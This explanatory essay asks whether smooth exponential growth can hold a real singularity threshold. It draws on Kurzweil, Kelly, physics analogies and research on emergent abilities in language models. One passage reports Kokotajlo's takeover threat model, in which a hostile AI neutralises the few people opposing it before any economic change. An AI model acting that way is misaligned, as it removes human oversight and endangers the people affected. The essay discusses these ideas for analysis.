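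In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) moved the knee by changing only the chart's vertical scale. A taller chart makes the knee appear later, and a shorter one makes it appear earlier. He suggested that if Kurzweil's knee isn't a feature of the curve, it could mean the moment when a process that is still growing exponentially begins to have a very serious impact on society, though he admitted that this is subjective. One of amitp's readers had proposed much the same definition in 2005, and thought the internet's knee fell somewhere between the first magazine covers about the "information superhighway" and the year 2000. The reader conceded that such a knee is a shaky basis for prediction.

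Modis uses his version of the knee to argue that no singularity will happen this century. He thinks all natural exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. When the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is about 15 percent above it, and beyond that nobody could confuse the two. He places the knees of American oil production, Moore's law and world population at between 7 and 13 percent of their ceilings. That leaves at most a fourteenfold rise after the knee, which he considers too little to be alarming.

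This calculation depends on his claim that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot seriously affect society. He supports it with those three cases and an analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can still eat. The claim is doubtful as a general rule, since an epidemic that has infected 2 percent of a country can fill its hospitals. If the ceiling for computing is very high, computing could transform the world long before its growth visibly slows.

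Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, accepts the same mathematics as Kelly but draws a milder conclusion. He writes that exponential curves have no singular points, but that there may well be "noteworthy points along the path". His examples are the origin of life, photosynthesis, and the future point at which the dominant form of life can no longer interbreed with the humans of this century. He denies only that anyone will look back and date the singularity. Tyler says that Kelly's essay echoed some of his own views, and he credits Lyle Burkhead with making the point about exponentials earlier.

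Part of Tyler's reason is that machines cannot overtake human intelligence on a particular day, because people differ widely and machines are already far ahead of them at some tasks and far behind at others. Machines also already help to design machines, so he sees no moment at which that loop will suddenly begin. These are good reasons to expect a gradual transition, but they don't show that the world afterward will be much like today's, and Tyler doesn't claim that it will.

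### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kelly makes a mistake when he supports his argument with a chart from Kurzweil's book. The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology. The vertical axis shows the time from each event to the next, the horizontal axis shows the time before the present, and both are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the right, so the gaps between events shrink as the events get nearer to the present.

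A logarithmic time axis never reaches the present. Equal steps along it go from 10,000 years ago to 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, then to five weeks ago and to less than four days ago. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before his book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about the prospects for AI, extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and Drum asked where they were.

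Drum's figures reveal the rule behind the line. Ten thousand years ago the gap between major inventions was several thousand years, a century ago it was a few decades, and a month ago it should have been a week. Each gap is very roughly a quarter of the distance from the present. Kelly observed that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have suggested that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but anybody else would do.)

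However, the two charts contradict each other. By this rule, a chart made in 2005 shows inventions around 1800 coming about fifty years apart, while a chart made in 1800 shows them coming a week apart. The actual pace of invention around 1800 is the same in both cases, so the line must depend partly on when the chart was made. People remember recent inventions in detail and old ones only if they were very important. A list made that way has longer gaps further back in time, even if inventions came at a steady pace.

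Exponential growth does not form a straight line on the Countdown chart, though Kelly believed it did and so took the chart as an example of self-similarity. A quantity that doubles every two years was at 3 percent of its present value ten years ago, 71 percent one year ago and 97 percent five weeks ago, so its curve flattens towards the right on a logarithmic time axis. Gaps between inventions that shrink in proportion to the time remaining are characteristic of a hyperbola like von Foerster's, with infinitely many inventions before the final date. That date would be a special point if it were fixed, but here it moves to whatever day someone redraws the chart.

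The proof of self-similarity does not depend on the chart, so that part of Kelly's argument still holds. But the chart was his evidence that growth has been exponential since the beginning of the cosmos, and losing it leaves that claim unsupported. World population grew superexponentially for most of history, and Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales rejected a plain exponential for all six of the information technologies they examined. In superexponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so people can tell an early stretch of the curve from a late one, and Franklin's view of the future would have differed from Kurzweil's.

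Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend the Countdown line. In an email that Washington Monthly published, he wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the quantity axis is logarithmic, and only after checking that the growth will not run into a limit. He added that the Countdown chart cannot extend into the future and that its only purpose is to show that change has accelerated in the past.

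The following May, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He told Kelly that such a trend should be extended on a chart with calendar years on a linear horizontal axis and the length of each shift on a logarithmic vertical axis. His book has a chart like this showing how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. A straight falling line on those axes means that the time halves at regular intervals but never reaches zero, so the trend has no final date.

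These rules are correct, but they mean that Kurzweil's chart, though called a countdown, doesn't count down to anything. If part of the slope comes from the choice of events, the chart is rather weak evidence even of past acceleration.

### Equal doublings with unequal consequences

Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He said infinity had never been part of the singularity metaphor, which he took from the event horizon around a black hole. But he thought smooth growth could still become explosive once it reached levels high enough to transform the world.

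His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. It grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, the first within a year, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later it grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, again in three doublings. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far deeper effects.

Kurzweil doesn't explain why the effects differed. One obvious reason is that the number of nodes grew a thousandfold in those ten years while the world's population did not. With roughly 6 billion people in the world, 80,000 nodes is one for every 75,000 people, and 80 million is one for every 75.

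Kurzweil made a similar point about chimpanzees, which Kelly had used as an example of a mind unable to build a better one. He placed chimpanzees just below the threshold for understanding their own intelligence. By his account, a few small genetic changes, amounting to tens of thousands of bytes of information, separate humans from their primate ancestors. Those changes, he said, gave humans a larger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a workable thumb, which enabled them to create technology.

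The best case against Kurzweil here comes from Kevin Kenny, in a comment under Felten's essay at Princeton CITP. Kenny argues that people seldom perceive absolute change, only proportional change. A clerk needed perhaps a minute to make a ledger entry, while a punched-card machine needed perhaps ten milliseconds, or 100 entries per second, which was an enormous improvement. Adding the same 100 operations per second to a machine that already performs billions would be "lost in the noise". Kenny writes that an exponential therefore looks the same wherever one stands. If he is right, no doubling matters more than any other, and Kelly's argument applies to the consequences of growth as well as to the curve.

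Kenny is surely right that the same absolute gain counts for less on a faster machine. But that doesn't mean the same proportional gain always counts equally, and the Arpanet is a clear counterexample. Three of its doublings went almost unnoticed, while three more a decade later brought it to a large part of the public.

The Arpanet example is less helpful for forecasting a singularity. Kurzweil knew which doublings had mattered because they had already happened, but a forecaster can't tell from the phrase "transformative levels" where the next such level lies. The internet also had its effects over several years and doublings, so even in his example it would be hard to identify the moment of transformation. That is consistent with his concession that the singularity is not a discrete event, but it is harder to reconcile with his date of 2045.

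### Phase transitions and the lily pond

When Kelly reposted his essay in 2026, a reader named Michael commented that he accepted the argument for smooth exponentials but denied that it settled anything about the singularity. Phase transitions, he wrote, are not about rates of change. (In a phase transition such as freezing, water turns to ice at zero degrees Celsius even if its temperature falls evenly.) He argued that the rules by which people coordinate could likewise "shift discontinuously even though the underlying variable changes continuously". He thought the question had always been whether new structures of coordination would emerge and reorganise everything beneath them. Michael saw signs that this was now happening but didn't list them, so his comment establishes only that it is possible.

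Someone, apparently Kelly, replied that Michael was right. The writer admitted confusing the phase transition with the intelligence explosion that might cause it, a confusion found in Kelly's essay, and agreed that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity.

If the reply is Kelly's, he conceded less than it seems. He had already written in 2006 that a coming shift to another level was real, although he thought people would not notice it while it was under way. His 2026 introductory note mentions a "shift point" that may already have passed, and an exponential has no such point. The essay also sorts minds into three types. The first can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot make one, the second can make a mind only about as smart as itself, and the third can make a mind smart enough to produce a still smarter one. Kelly doesn't know which type humans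 are. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends heavily on the answer, which a growth curve can't show.

Kelly shows that nothing in the shape of an exponential distinguishes one date from another. To conclude that the singularity never comes, he would also have to show that nothing outside the curve does, and he doesn't try to.

One of amitp's readers retells an old puzzle that shows the difference. The lilies on a pond double in area every day, and in 30 days they will cover it completely and kill everything else in the water. The owner decides to cut them back when they cover half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to save it. The lilies double once between day 29 and day 30, just as they do between day 9 and day 10, when they spread from about half a millionth of the pond to a millionth. Day 30 is special because of the size of the pond. The same lilies,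 growing at the same rate, would take until day 40 to cover a pond 1,024 times as large.

In general, a quantity that starts at $x_0$ and grows at the rate $k$ reaches the level $L$ at the time

$$t_L = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{L}{x_0}$$

so every level above the starting point has exactly one date. Self-similarity doesn't remove that date. After $s$ years, the lilies cover $e^{ks}$ times as much water, and their situation would be the same as before only if the pond had grown by the same factor.

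The date depends on the logarithm of the level, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the level and only moderately wrong about the date. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil mentions four ways of estimating how much computation would reproduce the functions of every region of the human brain, with results between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ computations per second. That hundredfold range is between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years if computing power doubles every two years. The estimates come from studying brains, and the growth curve only converts them into a year. The curve cannot be used to predict whether computers would do anything new on reaching that level.

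## What makes a level on a smooth curve a real threshold

The lily pond's last day was special because of the size of the pond, which the lilies did not determine. In general, a smoothly growing quantity crosses a real threshold when it reaches a level set by something other than its own growth, and the system behaves differently above that level than below it. The curve doesn't need a corner or jump there. A river can rise at a steady two centimetres an hour before and after it tops a levee, but the fields behind the levee flood only after it does.

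The idea is much older than talk of a technological singularity. In the *Science of Logic*, published between 1812 and 1816, the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel claimed that gradual changes of quantity bring changes of quality. One of his examples was cooling water, which suddenly turns to ice instead of thickening slowly like porridge. In an 1873 essay on science and free will, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the word "singular" for points where a small cause has a large effect. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and a tense political situation in which one word can start a war. Nothing becomes infinite in these examples, and the rock obeys the same laws of motion whether or not it falls.

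Hegel and Maxwell don't say how to tell which quantities have such points. Four kinds of threshold are relevant to the singularity, and some are much sharper than others.

### Overtaking a fixed quantity

Machines improve from year to year, while the human brain has hardly changed in thousands of years. If machine ability keeps rising, it will eventually pass human ability, even if the rise is smooth.

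Overtaking matters when something depends on which quantity is ahead. Suppose a clerk costs $20 an hour, a machine doing the same work costs $160, and the machine's price halves every two years. The prices are equal after six years, and after that the employer saves money by using the machine. The clerk is therefore likely to lose the job in the seventh year but not in the fifth, even though the machine's price falls by the same proportion in both years.

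Sometimes overtaking has little immediate effect. Chess players have ratings, and a player whose rating is $d$ points higher than an opponent's can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points. A program rated 400 points below the world champion should score 9 percent, an equal one 50 percent, and one rated 400 points above 91 percent. If the program gains 50 points a year, moving from 9 to 91 percent takes 16 years. There is a definite day on which it becomes the favourite, but its games that day look much like those of the week before.

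Outperforming people at one task may also change little outside it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century. They don't consider calculators intelligent, because a calculator cannot draw analogies between the rules it applies or adapt them to a new purpose.

### Criticality

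In a nuclear pile, as people called the first reactors, the reaction itself behaves differently above and below the threshold. A uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines $k$ as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1, sustains itself if $k$ equals 1, and grows if $k$ is above 1.

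Suppose that each event triggers $k$ others on average. One event then leads to $k$ events in the next generation, $k^2$ in the one after, and so on. Call the total $M$. Multiplying $M$ by $k$ gives the same sum without its first term, so $M - kM = 1$ and

$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. At $k = 1$ every generation adds another 1, and the total has no bound.

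| $k$ | Average total from one event | Average size of the 1,000th generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 | no bound | 1 |
| 1.001 | no bound | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | no bound | about 21,000 |

Raising $k$ smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001 changes it by a fifth of a percent, but a disturbance that would have died out by itself below 1 now grows on average until something else stops it, such as a lack of fuel or an operator inserting a control rod.

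An observer can see the threshold coming before the system reaches it. DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which a source supplies 1,000 neutrons a second to a reactor that is shut down. The neutron level is 2,500 a second at $k = 0.6$ and 71,400 at $k = 0.986$. An operator can plot $1/M$, much as Yakovenko did with population. It equals $1 - k$, so it falls in a straight line as $k$ rises and reaches zero at the critical point. If $k$ rises evenly in time, $M$ follows a hyperbola, so a steady change in the strength of a feedback can produce a blow-up in its effects.

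Alan Turing applied this picture to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Yudkowsky answers yes in his strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which improvements to AI take the place of ideas.

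Even this threshold is less dramatic than it may sound, because the figures in the table are averages and individual chains vary. If the number of neutrons that each neutron leads to follows a Poisson distribution, the simplest random pattern, a chain that starts with one neutron is certain to die out at $k = 1$. It has about a 2 percent chance of lasting forever at $k = 1.01$, and about 18 percent at $k = 1.1$. So the chance of a runaway reaction rises from zero without a jump, though its graph has a corner at $k = 1$.

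Speed also depends on how long a generation takes. At $k = 1.001$, a reaction needs 693 generations to double, which takes just over a minute if each lasts a tenth of a second. If each generation were instead an improvement to an AI system that took six months to make, doubling would take almost 350 years. A feedback loop can therefore become self-sustaining without anyone noticing a change.

### Change of phase

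A stove that supplies one kilowatt, with no heat loss, takes five and a half minutes to bring a kilogram of water from 20 degrees Celsius to its boiling point of 100 degrees. The temperature then stays at 100 degrees while another 38 minutes of heating turn the water into almost 1,700 litres of steam.

The water's volume jumps from about one litre to almost 1,700 when plotted against temperature, because all the boiling happens at 100 degrees. When plotted against the heat supplied, it changes continuously, with a sharp bend where boiling starts. People who disagree about whether a change was discontinuous may therefore just be plotting it against different variables.

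The boiling point also depends on pressure. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and above about 218 times normal air pressure it changes gradually from liquid-like to gas-like without boiling. A threshold can depend on other conditions like this, as long as it doesn't depend on the growing quantity, which here is the heat supplied.

Physicists can recognise such changes by the need for new variables to describe the system. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a fluid, which physicists can describe by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. They call this reorganisation emergence and write that there is "no requirement for discontinuity". By their account, a society could change phase while every statistic about it moved smoothly, if people needed different concepts to explain how it worked.

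### Points of no return

An aircraft accelerating for take-off passes a speed above which the pilot can no longer stop before the end of the runway. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3, reaching speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/4$ and stopping takes another $v^2/6$. On a 2,500-metre runway, these distances add up to the whole length when $v$ is about 77 metres per second, some 39 seconds after the start. The passengers feel nothing at that moment, even though braking any later would carry the aircraft off the end.

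In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies the same idea to AI, defining the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. It may come years before any AI system controls anything. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that it could also come before AI speeds up the world economy, because new technology takes years to spread through factories and offices, while a hostile AI system might only need to neutralise the few people opposing it. Weaker AI in the hands of people who dismiss the danger could have the same result.

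Kokotajlo takes a precedent from colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks this was already hard for anyone else to reverse. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it does show that a forecaster watching one smooth curve can miss a threshold in something the curve doesn't measure.

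A point of no return depends on what someone can do. A runway of 3,000 metres would raise the aircraft's limit to 85 metres per second, and better brakes would raise it further. Similarly, a government could still stop an AI project after the project's critics had lost all influence over it, so the government and the critics would have different points of no return. The limit can still be real for a given actor with given means, but it is much harder to locate than the boiling point of water, because that requires knowing what would have happened if people had acted differently. Kokotajlo himself expects influence to shrink gradually over a period, not to disappear on a single day.

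### Telling a threshold from a line on a chart

When a car's odometer turns from 99,999 to 100,000 kilometres, all its digits change and the car drives exactly as before. In miles the number isn't even round. Four questions separate such conventional lines from real thresholds:

- Did something other than the curve, and other than the person drawing it, set the level?
- Does the system behave differently above the level than below it?
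- Does the change still appear when somebody measures it in another reasonable way?
- Is the crossing short compared with the time people have to respond?

A nuclear pile easily passes the first three tests, and whether it passes the fourth depends on its generation time and how far above critical it is. A threshold can be real even if it is crossed slowly, but "event" is then a poor word for the crossing.

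"Human-level intelligence" largely meets the independence test, since nobody chose the abilities of the human brain to fit a computing trend. It is less clear that behaviour changes at that level. Good's argument requires machines that can improve machines by enough to keep the loop going, and this need not happen exactly when a machine matches a person. Thousands of cheap systems, each somewhat worse than a human engineer, might achieve it together, and a system better than any engineer might fail if each experiment took years.

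The answer also depends on the measure, both because machines are better at some tasks than others and because a machine could match people in ability before it matches them in price. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Its price would have to fall a hundredfold to match a researcher paid $100 an hour, which would take about 13 years if the price halved every two years. The economy might change little during that time, but one such machine could already be dangerous if its owners used it for politics or war.

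Human-level intelligence is therefore best understood as a range that probably contains several thresholds. The most important one for an intelligence explosion is the point at which AI research becomes self-sustaining. Judging how near that point is requires evidence about research, not exam scores.

Kurzweil's criterion for 2045 is weaker. The capacity of all human brains is a benchmark independent of the curve, but he chose the factor of a billion himself, and he names no process that works differently at a billion times that capacity than at a hundred million times.

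His date nonetheless changes little when the chosen level changes, because it depends only on the logarithm of the level. At one doubling every five or six months, replacing the billion with a million would bring the singularity forward by only four or five years. When growth is that fast, every level has a stable date, including levels at which nothing happens, so the stability of 2045 doesn't show that the date is well founded.

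### Thresholds with no exact location

Tim Tyler objected that there can be no particular day on which machines overtake people. One might go further and conclude that a boundary doesn't exist if nobody can locate it.

The paradox of the heap shows what is wrong with that conclusion. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating the step a million times implies that a million grains aren't a heap either, which is false. Philosophers disagree about which step fails. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know. Others think "heap" has borderline cases. Almost all agree that heaps differ from single grains.

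Latin became Italian in a similar way. Parents and children could always understand each other, and no year was the first year of Italian, but a Roman senator could not have understood a modern Italian newspaper. Latin and Italian are different languages even though no date marks the change from one to the other.

Physical thresholds can be slightly vague too. In theory, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large sample. Any finite amount of water changes phase over a range of temperatures, though in a kettle that range is far too narrow to measure.

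This reply shows that a threshold can be real without an exact location, but not that any particular vague boundary is a threshold. The boundary of "heap" is a weak candidate if behaviour has to change there, since 10,000 grains of sand behave much like 5,000. The steepness at which sand begins to slide is a better candidate, because the grains determine it and the slope gives way there. Someone who defends a vague singularity still has to say what would be different beyond it.

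### When the jump comes from the scoring

A more awkward objection is that an apparent threshold may come from the way we measure. Researchers have argued about this since 2022 for language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published results in which performance on particular tasks did not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

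"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted the scores of several families of models against training computation. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but PaLM, a larger Google model, scored above chance.

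For six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, and found that it rose even while the scores stayed flat. They accepted that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because some classification tasks showed them too.

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method explains most of the effect. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, and earns a mark only if all five digits are right. If the digits are independent, it earns the mark with probability $p^5$, which is 3, 17, 59 and 95 percent when $p$ is 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. A model whose accuracy on each digit improves steadily therefore seems to learn addition suddenly.

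They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement. When they set many more questions, even the small models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks just by choosing suitable scores.

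Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2,724 for 4,237 + 5,487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that performance on a few tasks, such as French-to-English translation, jumped even under scores that gave partial credit.

Some tasks are all or nothing, however they are scored. A safe with a five-digit code stays shut for a thief who knows only four of the digits. If the thief has probability $p$ of getting each digit right, independently of the others, the chance of opening the safe is $p^5$. When we ask whether a jump appears under other measures, we should therefore also ask where the cut-off comes from. If an examiner chose it, another examiner could remove the jump. A smoother score for the safe would show how much of the code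 the thief has, but the safe would still open only with all five digits.

Later experiments found sharp changes that scoring can't explain. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web pages mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Small models remembered almost none of the biographies, but above a certain size, models suddenly remembered most of them. When biographies made up a fifth of the text, one small model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The same transitions appeared in the models' prediction error, a continuous measure.

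Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model reduces its error most by storing whatever helps most often, so it stores web text first. Biographies become worth the capacity they use only when the model is large enough or the biographies are common enough. This transition is a good example of a real threshold on a smooth scale, and researchers can forecast where it will come because the critical share of biographies follows a simple power law in the size of the model.

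Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that both camps had overlooked chance. They trained hundreds of small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting points. The models trained on additions of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the proportion that succeeded generally rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model at each size will therefore often see a jump where the next model happens to fall into the successful group. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error. Similarly, in the nuclear pile just above criticality, a single chain either dies out or runs away, while the chance of a runaway rises smoothly.

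(The groups did not appear gradually, though. Below a minimum size no model succeeded, and at that size some suddenly did.)

By 2026 the dispute had moved from whether jumps exist to what underlies each one. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a cut-off can jump while the underlying quantity changes only in small steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends trusting a claimed jump more if it also appears with other scores and prompts, holds when easy and hard questions are analysed separately, and is supported by a search for the mechanism. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a capability may appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually, so looking inside a model doesn't always reveal a matching jump.

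Forecasting has also improved. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models and six tests to fit smooth curves to the best scores attainable with a given amount of computation. Curves fitted to earlier models matched the best scores of later models well on four of the tests, but in mathematics the best score attainable with the same computation kept rising. Because these curves track only the best scores among many models, they could easily be smooth even if individual models' scores jumped.

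van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt directly with the flat stretch that had defeated extrapolation in 2022. They gave small models adjustable amounts of help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. With help, models that had scored near zero began to score, and their results rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast the unaided score of one trained with a thousand times as many. The model solved 25.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low.

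Their formula allows for a flat stretch that ends at a particular scale, so the forecast still includes the late rise, but the rise is no longer a surprise. The method needs hints from worked solutions or a stronger model, so it is hard to use for abilities that neither people nor existing machines have.

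## A forecast that matter will be turned into computers

Suppose a forecaster sees the world's computing power doubling at regular intervals and extends the trend to a known threshold, the point at which the growth will have turned all the Earth's matter into computers. The forecaster names the year, and the forecast comes true. Computing power grew smoothly and everybody knew the date, but the human world is over because there is no ground, sea or air left for people to live in.

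Writers on the singularity had proposed the parts of this thought experiment by 2005. In the comments on Vinge's essay that Hanson collected in 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the next day's sunrise were the last before the Earth and Sun became computing elements. He didn't derive this from a trend, and he thought AI software might complete its runaway improvement in a fraction of a second. In the same collection, Bostrom counted the Earth's transformation into a giant computer within days among the most radical possibilities, and thought it would take nanotechnology as well as superintelligence. The smooth trend comes from Kurzweil. He divides history into six epochs, and in the last, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence saturates the matter and energy around it. He places this conversion of matter after the singularity, as a consequence of it.

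### Computronium and its physical limit

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as much as its mass and energy allow. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed it in 1991 as a programmable material for modelling almost any real object. Nobody has made any or knows how much computing a kilogram of it could do, but the laws of physics limit the amount.

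The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), derived the ceiling from quantum mechanics. To perform an operation, a computer has to pass from one state to another that differs detectably from it, as when a 0 becomes a 1. A system with average energy $E$ needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to do this, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant, so it can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second. The energy of a kilogram of matter is $mc^2$, or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives

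$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50} \text{ operations per second}$$

Dividing the work among many parts of the computer doesn't raise the total, because each part then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

A computer at this limit would have converted its whole mass into usable energy. Its temperature would be about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to "a small piece of the Big Bang". He warns that nobody may ever reach the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* later derived a limit a thousand times lower for computers that do many operations at once, and a billion times lower for those that do one at a time.

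### Seventy-eight doublings

To estimate when exponential growth in computing would use up the Earth's matter, the forecaster needs to know how much computing there is now, how much computing a kilogram of computronium can do, and the mass of the Earth.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate of the world's AI chips by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2026 they had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s, a chip made by Nvidia. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total was about 1.5 × 10²². (This leaves out ordinary computers, but even doubling the figure would change the result by only one doubling.)

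For computronium, assume 10²¹ operations per second per kilogram. That is about a million times what a kilogram of present AI hardware delivers, and still far below Lloyd's limit. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so as computronium it would perform 6 × 10⁴⁵ operations per second. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2 \frac{6 \times 10^{45}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} = \log_2 \left(4 \times 10^{23}\right) \approx 78.4$$

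At one doubling a year, the growth would use up all the Earth's matter in 2104. The table shows how much computronium there would be at earlier dates if all computing ran on it.

| Years before the end | Share of the Earth | Mass in kilograms | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | negligible | 15 | All AI chips of January 2026, rebuilt as computronium |
| 24 | 0.000006% | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | The top one or two metres of all land |
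| 12 | 0.02% | 1.5 × 10²¹ | The oceans |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.9 × 10²¹ | A layer of rock four kilometres deep over the whole surface |
| 1 | 50% | 3 × 10²⁴ | Half the planet |
| 0 | 100% | 6 × 10²⁴ | The planet |

Less than 0.1 percent of the Earth is computronium until ten years before the conversion is complete, and half of the Earth is converted in the last year. On a chart with a linear scale, the curve would look flat for almost seventy years.

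The percentages are misleading, though, because people live on a very thin layer of the planet. If the machines dig from the top down, farmland disappears about 24 years before the end, when the converted share is still far too small to show on a chart. The date that matters to people is therefore about 2080 rather than 2104. People would have longer if the machines started on other planets or deep underground.

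Real growth has been faster than one doubling a year. According to Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the Earth would last until 2071. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually do the same, because old chips will make up a shrinking share of it. With a nine-month doubling time, the Earth would last until 2084.

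AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil confused these two measures when he dated the singularity, by comparing the capacity of all human brains with the computing power that industry makes in a year instead of with all the computing power in existence.

### The argument from computronium

The thought experiment supports an argument with three premises:

1. The case is coherent: it contains no contradiction and breaks no law of physics.
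2. The growth is smooth, and the forecaster knows the date in advance.
3. If anything deserves to be called a singularity, this event does.

If all three are true, a singularity requires neither a jump nor surprise about its date.

The case only has to be possible, not likely. The conclusion is about what the idea of a singularity requires, and one possible case is enough to refute a claim about requirements. If somebody says kings are rich by definition, a story about a poor king is a good answer even if no such king ever lived. Because the argument is only about the idea, it doesn't show whether a real singularity would be sudden.

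### Whether the case is possible

The assumed figure for computronium is more than 10²⁹ times below Lloyd's limit, but heat is a much tighter constraint. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose the converted Earth keeps its present size and has a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin, or about 730 degrees Celsius. It then radiates about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, enough to remove the heat from erasing 3 × 10³⁹ bits per second. Since it performs 6 × 10⁴⁵ operations per second, at most one operation in two million can erase a bit.

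This doesn't make the case impossible. As Lloyd notes, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which need not erase anything. The builders would have to make almost every step reversible or spread the planet's matter out to give it far more surface to cool from, and either would be much harder than making faster chips.

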